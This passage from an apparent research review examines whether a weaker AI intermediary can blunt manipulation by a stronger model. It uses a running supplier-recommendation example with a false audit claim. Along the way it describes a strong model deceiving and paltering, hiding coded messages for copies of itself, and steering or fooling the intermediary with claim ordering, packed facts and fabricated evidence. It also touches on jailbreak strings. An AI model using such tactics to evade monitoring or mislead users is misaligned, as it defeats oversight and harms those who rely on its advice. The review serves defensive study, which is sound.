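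The result also depended on the rewriter's assigned role. When researchers told LLaMA3 it was a tabloid journalist, a neutral request to paraphrase typically made the text more persuasive. Among right-wing political roles, the more extreme ones produced more persuasive language, and only the centre-right politician toned texts down on average. A company that gives its rewriter a lively brand personality could undo the protection without noticing.

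All these scores describe language. Nobody measured whether either text in a pair changed a reader's mind, and differences are easier to see when two texts are side by side than in ordinary reading. Feroz and Kunst showed the original and softened headlines together to 100 conservatives, who rated the softened ones less biased against conservatives (59.4 versus 63.1 on a 100-point scale). Another 176 conservatives read only one version of each headline, and their ratings of bias did not differ significantly between versions. People who read an intermediary's output also see only one version.

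Inoshita's system is a more recent test of what a small, cheap model can do. It rewrote 800 news texts in neutral wording, both with and without a sentence of background at the end. A separate classifier estimated the anger, fear and surprise in each text and added them into a stimulus score between 0 and 1.

| Version | Stimulus score | Reduction | Similarity to original | Contradicts original | Reading ease |
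|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.482 | – | – | – | 39.9 |
| Neutral wording | 0.419 | 13.1% | 0.846 | 1.9% | 30.2 |
| Neutral wording and background | 0.389 | 19.3% | 0.827 | 3.6% | 34.5 |

The contradiction rates are low, but 1.9% of 800 texts is still about 15 rewrites that conflict with the original reports. The neutral versions were also harder to read. Part of the larger reduction in the last row probably comes from the classifier averaging over an extra sentence that contains little emotion.

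Neutral wording cut the score by about a fifth for sports, business and science, but not at all for world news. Reports of wars and terrorist attacks need words like "explosion", so an editor who must keep the facts also has to keep the emotion. A manipulative adviser can exploit facts that are emotional in themselves. For example, a true account of one factory fire at supplier B would frighten a purchasing manager in any wording.

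Inoshita did not test the system on human readers. A classifier found less anger in the text, but that does not show that people would decide more calmly.

### Effects on readers

In studies that did ask people, the effect of calmer wording was small and sometimes the opposite of the intended one. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, GPT-4o rewrote 250 pairs of arguments with more or less emotion, and annotators chose the more convincing argument in each pair. Changing the emotion did not alter the ranking in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the source of the arguments.

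When emotion did change the ranking, whether it helped or hurt depended on the subject. In parliamentary debates, it helped an argument more often than it hurt, by about 8 percentage points. In a set of German arguments on health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%, so calmer wording would have made many of those arguments more convincing. Advice about suppliers is probably closer to the German arguments than to the parliamentary debates, because readers expect evidence in it.

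*Comparing the Emotional Impact of Thematic Versus Episodic Framing in Visualization Text* (2026) reports that changing the text that accompanied a chart strongly affected viewers' emotions but had no direct effect on their attitudes to gun policy. Viewers whose negative emotions rose more also increased their support for gun control more, so the text may still have influenced attitudes indirectly, through emotion. It is hard to change attitudes with a single chart on a subject where most people have made up their minds, and a manager with no view on pump seals might be easier to persuade.

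Wording can matter a lot in some settings. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a well-known survey result from the 1980s in which only 20% of Americans wanted more spending on "welfare", but 65% thought the government spent too little on "assistance to the poor". Two or three words account for most of the difference. A paraphrasing intermediary could remove this effect, but it could also introduce it, because it has to call the programme something and no neutral term exists.

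Feroz and Kunst came closest to testing neutral rewriting directly, using ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American broadcaster. In the first experiment, the model could only replace charged words with milder ones, such as changing an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act to "criticism" of it. Conservative readers trusted the softened headlines no more than the originals (a difference of 0.05 on a seven-point scale) and were no more open to the views in them.

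In the second experiment, the model could restructure whole sentences. It turned a flat accusation into a claim that some people held, and changed "is" to "could". This time conservatives' trust rose by 0.37 points and liberals' by 0.16. Across both groups, readers became slightly more willing to consider the writer's perspective. The rewriting was not strictly neutral, because the instruction asked for a style that would appeal to conservatives, and the factual claims were judged to have changed somewhat in 38% of side-by-side judgements. The study measured trust and openness, and a reader can trust a headline without changing any opinion.

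That rise in trust is a warning for an intermediary. Feroz and Kunst wanted conservatives to give liberal journalism a fairer hearing, so more trust counted as success. The purchasing manager, however, would be better off trusting the supplier message less. Its compliment and its "sign today" are clumsy enough to make some readers suspicious, and the paraphrase removes them but leaves the false audit in a message that now sounds sober. Chakrabarty and colleagues' rewriting had similar effects. On five-point scales, judges' ratings of fear fell from 3.36 to 2.39 for arguments that appealed to fear, while ratings of trustworthiness rose from 3.24 to 3.52 for partisan arguments.

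One simulation suggests that removing a message's clumsy parts could make it much more persuasive. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), AI agents read a post in favour of remote work, with or without a final sentence dismissing anyone who disagreed. Agents who disagreed with the post moved towards its position by an average of 0.23 without that sentence and 0.06 with it.

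Simulated readers are a poor guide to this question. Feroz and Kunst repeated their first experiment with six OpenAI models playing the participants, using the real participants' profiles. All six models predicted that swapping words would reduce perceived bias and raise trust, but it did not do so for people. The models seem to react to emotive vocabulary much more than people do, so tests of a paraphrasing intermediary on simulated readers are likely to overestimate how well it works.

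### Persuasion that the rewriter adds

A rewriter's own style can persuade. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT then produced their own versions, which the writers could edit but mostly left alone. In the last of five studies, 7,996 other people rated their agreement with several proposals from 0 to 100 before and after reading a paragraph about each, without knowing who or what had written it. The AI versions shifted their ratings 1.41 points further than the human ones did.

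The AI versions' persuasive advantage came from the paragraphs that the AI had changed most. Röttger and colleagues had earlier collected readers' ratings of each paragraph on 20 qualities, such as clarity, confidence and friendliness, and they used the gap between the two versions' ratings to measure distortion. The AI version was 2.87 points more persuasive than the original in the 200 pairs with the largest gap, and no more persuasive in the 200 pairs with the smallest gap.

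In the persuasion study, the models worked from the writers' bullet points and never saw the paragraphs they were competing with, so the results were not paraphrases in the usual sense. When the models were given the full paragraph and told to rewrite it, readers' ratings shifted by 4.8 points on average, compared with 10.2 points when the models worked from bullet points. Röttger and colleagues did not test how persuasive those closer rewrites were, but the pairs with little distortion suggest that the gain in persuasiveness would be small.

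The AI changed readers' impressions most where the human writing was weak. It made the least confident writers seem 18.3 points more confident, but the most confident ones only 2.6 points more. A strong model's message is already fluent and assured, so a weaker model has less to improve and seems unlikely to make it much more persuasive. The risk is greater if the weaker model writes a new message from extracted points, because it then supplies more of the explanation itself.

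Selecting among several AI rewrites reduced distortion more than instructing the AI to avoid it. AI assistance made writers' political positions look more extreme than their own paragraphs did, by 7.4 points in one of the studies. Adding an instruction to preserve the writer's position reduced this to 6.2 points, which was not a statistically significant change. When the AI instead produced ten candidate paragraphs, and two trained scoring models were used to pick the one whose apparent position was closest to that of the writer's own text, the distortion fell to 3.4 points.

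An intermediary could use this method by drafting several paraphrases and sending the one that a scoring model, perhaps one like Pauli and colleagues', rates least persuasive. Hackenburg's team used the same kind of selection in reverse, to make a persuader stronger. Nobody seems to have tested whether choosing the least persuasive paraphrase would protect readers. The scoring model would need to be trained on real changes of opinion, because one trained on how persuasive a text sounds would mainly select dull prose.

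### Propaganda in new words

If persuasion depended heavily on phrasing, replacing every sentence in a piece of propaganda should weaken it. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, using a survey of 8,221 Americans in December 2021. They took six articles from covert campaigns probably backed by Russia or Iran. For each article, they gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the one or two sentences that made the main point, and three propaganda articles on other subjects as style examples. GPT-3 wrote three new articles on each topic. Respondents then said whether they agreed with the main claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall with Mexico.

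| What respondents read | Agreed with the claim | Gain over no article (points) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% | – | – |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 | 0% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% | 19.1 | 17% |
| GPT-3's articles that made the claim, 16 of 18 | 45.6% | 21.2 | 8% |

Although almost none of the original propaganda's wording was left, at least four fifths of its effect remained. About half of the small loss came from two articles that did not make the propaganda's claim. When Goldstein and colleagues excluded those articles, the difference in effect was no longer statistically significant.

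GPT-3 was imitating propaganda, so its articles may have replaced one set of rhetorical devices with another, whereas a neutral rewriter would use fewer. The experiment shows that a false claim can keep most of its persuasive effect when a different writer writes a new text around it, but it can't show how persuasive the claim would be without rhetorical devices.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. The site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word until September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main points. The rewritten articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not significant,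 and readers of both sets found the site equally credible.

This is weaker evidence about paraphrasing than it first appears, because the two sets contained different stories, ten from each period, and the site had changed its sources at about the same time. Its operators had also asked the model for slant. Notes that the model left in some articles by mistake mention a cynical tone towards the US government and favourable treatment of Republicans. An honest intermediary would be told to remove slant. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that rewording alone neutralises a message whose main claim survives. They don't show whether a deliberately flat version would remove 10% of the effect or 40%.

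### Signals that depend on exact wording

Paraphrasing works much better against threats that depend on exact wording. Some attacks on language models add a string of characters to a prompt that looks like gibberish to a person but leads the model to ignore its safety training. A second model that restates the request in ordinary language tends to destroy the string, even if it doesn't detect the attack. The same reasoning applies to a code that a strong model might hide in its choice of words for another copy of itself to read.

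Most manipulation of people survives paraphrasing because it works through meaning. The "welfare" example is an exception, as are jingles, slogans and any phrase that works by repetition. An intermediary could break those without noticing them, just as it breaks the gibberish.

*D-Judge* (2026) extends the idea from prompts to answers, rewriting a model's answers while preserving their meaning. It defends against jailbreaks that try to get forbidden material out of a model over several turns of conversation. It tells the rewriter to reduce potential "harm, manipulation, or unethical behavior", which is close to the instruction an intermediary against manipulation would need. The rewriter must keep the key facts, may not add warnings, and should use hedging words such as "might" and "in theory".

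Under that instruction, the manager might read that supplier A's factory "may have passed" a safety audit, which is slightly better than the false claim that it did. But the rewriter can't tell which claim to doubt, so it also writes that A "may" charge 6% less and "could" deliver in four days. Both of those facts are certain, and the manager needs them to decide.

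## Does summarising remove more than paraphrasing?

Unlike a paraphrase, a summary leaves out some of a message's claims, so it could remove more of the persuasive effect. But the intermediary has to choose which claims to keep. A summary of the supplier message could keep the false claim about the audit and drop the true one about twelve years' experience.

The evidence is again indirect. It comes from AI summaries of news, reviews, research and search results, and from persuaders instructed to be brief.

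### Three ways to design the summary

The simplest design is a word limit, which software can enforce without understanding the text. Models follow such limits only loosely. When Hackenburg and colleagues wanted their AI persuaders to average about 51 words per message, some models kept writing too much and others too little, so the researchers had to reset each model's target every day. An intermediary could handle this by asking for a new draft whenever one is too long. The more serious problem is that a word limit doesn't determine how many claims remain. A model can meet it by dropping padding, as GPT-4 did when told to be brief in the conspiracy experiments, and keep most of the evidence.

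Under a claim limit, the intermediary lists the checkable claims in the message and passes on a fixed number of them, so it needs a rule for choosing. If it keeps the claims that best support the recommendation, it edits the message in the strong model's favour. Keeping the most relevant claims is better, but the claim about a safety audit would survive because it is relevant to a buyer. Choosing three of the supplier message's five main claims at random would give each a 60% chance of surviving, whether true or false. A strong model could also pack facts together, as in "A's audited factory delivers in four days", which looks like one claim but contains two.

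The third design starts from the user's question. The intermediary fills in required headings, such as reasons for choosing A, reasons against it, and what is uncertain.

| Design | What the manager might read | False audit | Hot-water failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 20 words | Choose A. It costs 6% less than B, delivers in four days instead of nine, and passed a safety audit. | Kept | Missing |
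| Limit of three claims | A charges 6% less than B. A delivers in four days. A's factory passed a safety audit last spring. | Kept | Missing |
| Required headings | For A: lower price, faster delivery, twelve years' experience, a reported audit. Against A: the message gives no reasons. Uncertain: when the offer ends, and whether an audit report exists. | Kept, but marked as unsupported | Missing, but the gap is visible |

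All three versions remove the compliment and "sign today". The three-claim version also loses B's delivery time, so the manager can't tell whether four days is fast.

The strong model's message contains only arguments for A, so a faithful summary under a word or claim limit will too. Shortening may even make the case for A look cleaner. Adding headings doesn't supply the missing facts either, but an honest entry such as "the message gives no reasons" shows the manager what to ask next. Since a summary with headings still passes on nearly every claim in the original, it can protect the manager only by exposing gaps.

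That protection depends on the intermediary leaving a heading empty when it has nothing to put there. If it fills the heading with generic objections from its general knowledge, the manager gets a weak case against A and a false impression of balance. The strong model could create the same impression by mentioning one trivial drawback. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) tested 1,800 AI summaries of clinical trials, written from templates for doctors, patients and insurers, and found that unsupported claims were the most common failure. Williams mainly compared models with each other, so the templates may not have caused these claims.

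The intermediary may also be a poor judge of what the other side would say. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models shown one-sided arguments often shifted their own answers towards the side argued for. Readers can also see a balanced answer as one-sided. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), participants complained of one-sidedness in 60% of the single-sided AI answers they disliked and 45% of the balanced answers they disliked.

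### Search summaries that changed attitudes without adding facts

A summary can persuade people through its selection of facts, even when they already have all of those facts in front of them. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four that were neutral. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the same results, with instructions to stress only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw the results without a summary.

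The table shows how far each summary moved people towards its own side on six-point scales, compared with the control group. The figures in brackets are standardised effect sizes.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 (0.25) | 0.40 (0.27) |
| Intention to use the product | 0.15 (0.09), not significant | 0.35 (0.21) |
| Support for a related policy | 0.06 (0.04), not significant | 0.34 (0.23) |

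Two summaries of the same twelve results left readers' attitudes about 0.77 points apart. A summary of harms changed attitudes by about a quarter of a point more when it was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle. Participants who saw a summary spent no longer on the page than the control group, so extra reading time doesn't explain the result.

The researchers told GPT-4o to slant these summaries, and nobody would give an intermediary that instruction. But an honest intermediary can still write a one-sided summary if the strong model's message is one-sided. The effect could be larger than in the experiment, because the manager would not have the other results on the same page. It could be smaller, because participants were browsing a static page they had not searched for and had little reason to look closely. Summaries of benefits changed attitudes most among people who knew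 little about the subject or had more trust in AI. A manager who is new to pump seals and relies on a trusted intermediary fits both descriptions.

Letting readers see the underlying evidence may help, depending on whether they see it before or after the summary. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products before and after reading an AI summary and a set of customer reviews. The researchers had edited real summaries to make them favourable or unfavourable. A summary moved attitudes by about 0.89 points on a five-point scale when people read it before the reviews, and by about 0.39 when they read it afterwards. When the summary and reviews disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews. They also rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more.

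For the purchasing manager, the equivalent of the reviews is the suppliers' files, including the returns data. But putting the strong model's full message below the summary would bring back everything the intermediary had cut.

### How accurate and how neutral AI summaries are

The largest recent measurement is *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026). It covers 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles, produced by the summary tools in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. On average, 82.8% of a summary's sentences were supported by the source article, 14.7% could not be verified from it, and 2.5% contradicted it. Summaries had roughly ten sentences, so there was about one contradiction for every four summaries. Most errors were loose wording or added background, and invented claims made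 up less than 1% of sentences.

Summarising reduced the slant of 30.8% of the ideologically slanted articles. It reduced anger in 56.1% of the angry articles but fear in only 21.2% of the fearful ones, and fear appeared in 11.7% of the summaries of articles that had none. So the summaries, like paraphrases, removed tone more reliably than point of view. The summarising tools were not instructed to neutralise anything, and an intermediary that was might do better.

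Edge reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. Chrome and Comet did not show this difference. Xia and colleagues suggest that some of the party differences they found reflect how writers express support and hostility, rather than a political preference in the tools. Whatever the cause, a strong model could learn which style of advocacy a particular intermediary tends to leave unchanged. All these figures describe the text, because the study did not test effects on readers.

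Summaries can also broaden a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes: dropping a quantity, so that a finding about some patients becomes a statement about patients in general; changing a result from past to present tense; and turning a finding into a recommendation. The supplier's files might show that A delivered its last six orders in four days. Shortening this to "A delivers in four days" turns it into a promise about future orders.

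Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. Such conclusions appeared in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries after a simple request, and in 80 after a request to avoid inaccuracies. Across the models tested, asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely. Setting the model to choose its most predictable wording reduced the odds of one by 76%. For full medical articles, the odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries of the same articles.

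Peters and Chin-Yee tested models released between 2023 and early 2025, and current ones may behave differently. However, the newer models in the study tended to overgeneralise more than the older ones, so capability alone did not fix the problem. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect, so the choice of intermediary matters.

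If the intermediary is a small model, it may change the tone of what it summarises. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four small or older models summarise product reviews and news interviews. The summary's overall tone differed from the source's in about 22% of cases. With reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which would be useful when the source is a sales pitch. With interviews, 7% to 9% of summaries were negative when the source was neutral.

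### What cutting 37 claims to 12 might remove

Suppose an intermediary cut a conversation from 37 checkable claims to 12, as the limits on length and speed did in the 2026 policy experiments.

Hackenburg and colleagues found an association of 0.30 points per claim in 2025, with a plausible range from 0.23 to 0.38. As a first estimate, removing 25 claims would therefore remove 7.5 points (5.8 to 9.5), more than half of the unrestricted models' effect of 13.9 points. This is probably too high, because the conversations behind the association averaged only 5.6 claims and the relationship seems to flatten as the number grows. The restricted persuaders also lost only 4.2 points, even though they were writing more slowly as well.

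The results for the coached debaters suggest an even lower figure. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to their conversations, a 54% increase, for a total of roughly 4.6. They were as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made 12. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, a curve drawn through the coached debaters and the unrestricted AI predicts a loss of about 2.2 points.

| Basis of the estimate | Fall in effect (points) | Share removed |
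|---|---|---|
| 0.30 points per claim | 7.5 | 54% |
| Observed fall, with replies also slowed | 4.2 | 30% |
| Curve through coached debaters and unrestricted AI | 2.2 | 16% |

Summarising probably removes somewhat more of the persuasive effect than paraphrasing, but it also removes most of the information. Cutting two thirds of the claims would remove between 15% and 30% of the effect, on a cautious estimate, whereas GPT-3's complete rewording of propaganda removed 8% to 17%. The subjects and measures differ too much for a close comparison.

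Even this estimate may not hold, because the association may not be causal. No experiment varied only the number of claims. The instructions and training that produced more claims also changed which claims the models made and how they argued. In the 2025 experiments, the number of claims explained only 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. A high count may partly be a sign of a well-informed argument, which could keep most of its persuasive effect after claims are deleted. The result for the brief version that Costello and colleagues tested fits this explanation, but their experiment was too small to confirm it.

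How much persuasive effect a summary removes also depends on which claims it drops. If 37 claims were ranked from most to least persuasive, and each had 90% of the effect of the one before, keeping 12 at random would remove 68% of their combined effect on average, while keeping the 12 most persuasive would remove only 27%. A strong model that expects a summary can push the intermediary towards keeping its most persuasive claims by putting them first, repeating them or labelling them as essential.

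With some intermediaries, a stronger model might get the claims it wants into the summary just by putting them first. Alessa and colleagues compared each summary with the beginning, middle and end of its source, and in about 6% of cases it was clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle. One of their more successful remedies was to summarise each third of the text separately, at equal length, and join the results. A stronger model that knew about this remedy could put one strong claim in each third. An intermediary would be harder to exploit if it chose claims by their relevance to the user's question before looking at how the message arranges them.

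The figure of 37 is also unusually high. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a median of 7 claims per conversation for a newer model given a persuasion prompt from the 2025 experiments. A limit of 12 claims would not change a typical conversation of that kind or the supplier message. An intermediary would have to limit each reply, and 12 claims over the six or so exchanges in a policy conversation is about two per reply. If the manager received only two claims about the suppliers, they would probably ask for more, and each further answer could add two more.

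## Can a weaker model catch falsehoods and misleading omissions?

Paraphrasing or summarizing a message doesn't check it against the facts, so the invented safety audit can still reach the purchasing manager. An intermediary could instead look up each claim, question the strong model about its evidence, or work out its own answer and compare it with the strong model's. How much these checks can achieve depends partly on how much of a manipulative message's effect comes from its false claims.

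### When a persuader has to keep to the truth

The best evidence comes from four experiments in which Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 3,996 Americans to a model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory. Each person named a theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The procedure was otherwise close to that of *Just the Facts*.

In the first two experiments, the researchers let GPT-4o invent evidence. In the third, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A separate model with web access scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims that scored below 40 as false.

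| GPT-4o version | Argued | Change in belief (points) | Average accuracy | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | For | +13.6 | 65.0 | 26.5% |
| Safeguards removed | Against | −12.1 | 77.2 | 11.8% |
| Ordinary safeguards | For | +11.9 | 67.5 | 22.8% |
| Ordinary safeguards | Against | −12.9 | 87.0 | 4.5% |
| Ordinary safeguards, accurate claims only | For | +4.6 | 85.6 | 5.9% |
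| Ordinary safeguards, accurate claims only | Against | −11.0 | 89.9 | 4.0% |

The truth instruction reduced the effect of arguing for a conspiracy by about 62% and left the effect of arguing against one about the same. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards alone made almost no difference.

An intermediary that deleted false claims would probably not remove 62% of the effect, because part of that reduction came from GPT-4o changing sides. In 14.8% of the conversations under the truth instruction, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory. It often began with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. Where GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, which was 64% of its earlier effect. By this rough accounting, weaker arguments lowered the average effect by about 4 points, and changing sides lowered it by another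 3.

Deleting a false claim does not change which side the strong model argues for, so 36% is a better guide than 62% to what perfect claim checking would remove. Deletion might remove somewhat more than 36%, because it would leave gaps where the false claims were. The truthful GPT-4o must have replaced most of its false claims with true ones, since it made almost as many checkable claims per conversation as before (12.0 against 12.6). However, a real intermediary would miss some false claims, which would lower the figure.

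False claims may not have caused most of the persuasion. Among conversations with the ordinary GPT-4o, the most accurate quarter still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the overall average. The fourth experiment, which used newer models that were again allowed to invent evidence, also suggests this.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Tried to do so | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
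|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Among the three models that mostly followed the instruction, the one with the fewest false claims changed beliefs the most, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so a test with GPT-5.2 as the strong model would make almost any intermediary look effective.

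To undo the harm, the researchers showed participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy a notice that the AI might have used false information, then had them talk to a second model that rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending below where it had started. The correcting model was GPT-4o in every experiment, including the fourth, where the persuaders were newer and more capable. So a weaker model can rebut a stronger one's falsehoods well enough to reverse their effect. But GPT-4o had two advantages that an intermediary lacks. It could see the persuader's instructions, and the participants already knew that they had probably been misled.

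### True claims and a false conclusion

Costello and colleagues explain the remaining effect by distinguishing local truth from global truth. A message is locally true if each of its claims is true, and globally true if the conclusion it argues for is true. Paltering means using a locally true message to argue for a false conclusion. The truthful GPT-4o appears to have paltered by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

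The supplier message does the same by making true claims and not mentioning hot water. "An offer like this won't last" is also true, since every offer ends, but it implies that tomorrow will be too late. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classes leaving out the returns data as omission and the remark about the offer as "pragmatic distortion", which misleads through framing, emphasis or implication.

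Paltering also misleads language models. *MisleadQA* (2026) pairs true but irrelevant statements with false but relevant ones, both supporting the same wrong answer. Models chose the wrong answer even when they recognised, if asked separately, that the true statement was irrelevant. Adding the correct and relevant fact nearly removed the effect of the true statement, but the false statement still misled models, especially when it came first.

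The readers in this study were models choosing among five options. If people respond similarly, an intermediary should treat misleading omissions and falsehoods differently. Adding the failure rate in hot water might be enough to correct the impression left by A's twelve years of experience. If the manager has already read that an audit took place, a note saying it never happened might not be enough, so the intermediary should remove the claim.

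### Why an omission is harder to find than an error

Checking an answer can take less skill than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone with a calculator can check proposed factors by multiplying them. An intermediary might similarly confirm a delivery time that it would have struggled to find in hundreds of pages of supplier files.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) found this pattern in difficult mathematics. When models checked their own solutions step by step, the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. This shows only that the models did better than a checker that approved every step, since such a checker would score exactly the share of steps that were right.

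A stronger model's errors are also harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models both to answer questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning and to check the answers. Checkers rejected far fewer of the wrong answers from stronger models than of those from weaker ones. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them, but on very easy or very hard questions a stronger checker sometimes had little advantage over a weaker one.

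These experiments tested errors in what a text contains. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, explain why omissions are different. Suppose a reviewer can name any item and always learn correctly whether it belongs in a complete answer. Any item the answer wrongly includes is on the page, so the reviewer can expose it with one query. But the reviewer has to think of a missing item before asking about it.

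Suppose two situations agree about every listed item, but the list is complete in one and missing an important item in the other. The reviewer gets the same replies in both until it happens to name the missing item. So even a reviewer that never misjudges an item can't certify that nothing is missing, unless it can check every candidate or has some other guarantee of completeness. For the supplier message, S* is everything the manager needs to know. An intermediary with only the message can't rule out an omission, but one with the files can at least check every record in them.

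Chen and colleagues also planted errors in lists of words that fitted a given meaning and had three models of different sizes review the lists. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrongly added words. The two smaller models found only 10% and 15% of the missing words, and the largest found 37.5%. But the largest also proposed an average of 5.5 additions to lists that were already complete, though some of these may have been valid words that the reference dictionary lacked.

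Models struggle to find omissions even when they can compare a text with its original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted. The best of 14 models scored 71 out of 100 at listing what was missing, while three of the models scored at least 86 at finding insertions. The researchers suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which links each part of a text to other parts, has nothing to link to where a passage is missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores considerably, but an intermediary that knew where to put the placeholders would already have found the omissions. The models tested are now old, but the 2026 results above show the same weakness.

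### Checking each claim against sources

To check a message, the intermediary splits it into separate claims, searches for evidence on each, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is inconclusive. It can do this even if it can't work out which supplier is better, but it needs sources that the strong model can't alter, and it has to recognise whether a source is about the same factory, product and period as the claim.

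A small model may be able to catch falsehoods about as well as a somewhat larger one. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 real claims, each with the relevant evidence mixed in with passages about other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) judged 186 claims correctly. A 27-billion-parameter model from the same family judged 156 correctly, mainly because it declined to decide far more often. When it did decide, it was no more accurate. Asking the smaller model five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict raised its total to 196.

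A score of 62% to 65% is still poor for a checker that already has the right evidence. The researchers included extra claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence, so a more ordinary mix might be easier. When they removed the relevant evidence, the models still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims, perhaps from memory.

The claim about the safety audit would test this ability to leave a question open. A search would find no report, but factories don't always publish their audits, so the intermediary could honestly conclude only that the claim is unsupported. If the message had named an auditor, the intermediary could contact them and establish that the claim is false.

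Fabricated evidence is a more serious threat. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 correctly rejected 95% of the most difficult false claims when it saw no fabricated evidence. When it did see fabricated evidence, it rejected only 39% after one round and 25% after five. An intermediary should therefore collect its own evidence and give little weight to documents that the strong model provides. This protection fails if the strong model can edit the supplier database or publish web pages that the intermediary will later find.

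Claim checking also doesn't catch paltering. The price, the delivery time and the twelve years of experience would all pass, and the manager might trust them more as a result. *RCMN* (2026) found that models given only a claim and its context could often tell how readers were likely to interpret a message and what its author wanted, but were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled when that depended on omitted information or outside evidence. An intermediary with the same limits might recognize the supplier message as a sales pitch without being able to say what is wrong with it.

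### Questioning the strong model

Dassanayake and colleagues call their questioning procedure inquiry. The intermediary challenges a claim before the reader sees it, and withholds the claim if the strong model can't defend it to a set standard. They would use inquiry only for suspicious claims and claims that an important decision depends on, such as those about the audit and the timing of the offer.

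The intermediary should judge claims by their support, because it cannot reliably tell whether the strong model believes what it writes. Cooney and Africa (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four kinds of lie detector and concluded that none can support high-confidence statements about a model's beliefs. Asking the strong model whether it is sure about an audit therefore achieves little. It is better to ask which firm carried out the audit, on what date and under what report number, because the intermediary can then confirm the answer with that firm.

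The intermediary therefore has to know what good support looks like for each kind of claim and be able to confirm the details independently. If it accepts the strong model's word, asking for support can make matters worse, because the manager may then read about an invented audit, complete with an auditor's name and a report number. A persuasive reply could also mislead the intermediary itself. Even an honest strong model may have no document to support a true claim, for example if A's sales office gave the delivery time by telephone.

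Inquiry is less promising against omissions, but it can lead the strong model to replace an omission with a false statement, which the intermediary can check. Suppose the intermediary asks what in the files counts against supplier A. If the strong model answers "nothing", the files will show that this is false. A cleverer reply would mention "a few returns in demanding conditions", which is true but still misleading. Asking for the failure rate of each supplier's seals at each water temperature would leave less room for evasion, but an intermediary would probably ask that only if it already suspected a problem with heat.

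### Writing an independent answer first

An intermediary could also answer the manager's question before reading the strong model's message, and then compare the two answers. Reading the message first could bias the intermediary's answer. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which a model that had seen an earlier score moved its judgement towards that score, even when told to disregard it. An intermediary that first reads "Go with supplier A" may likewise search the files for reasons to agree.

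Chandler's *TruthBot*, an early example, shows users an honest model's answer beside the adviser's. The honest answer includes the strongest evidence on every side and the points on which experts agree. A third model compares the two answers and predicts whether the adviser is manipulative.

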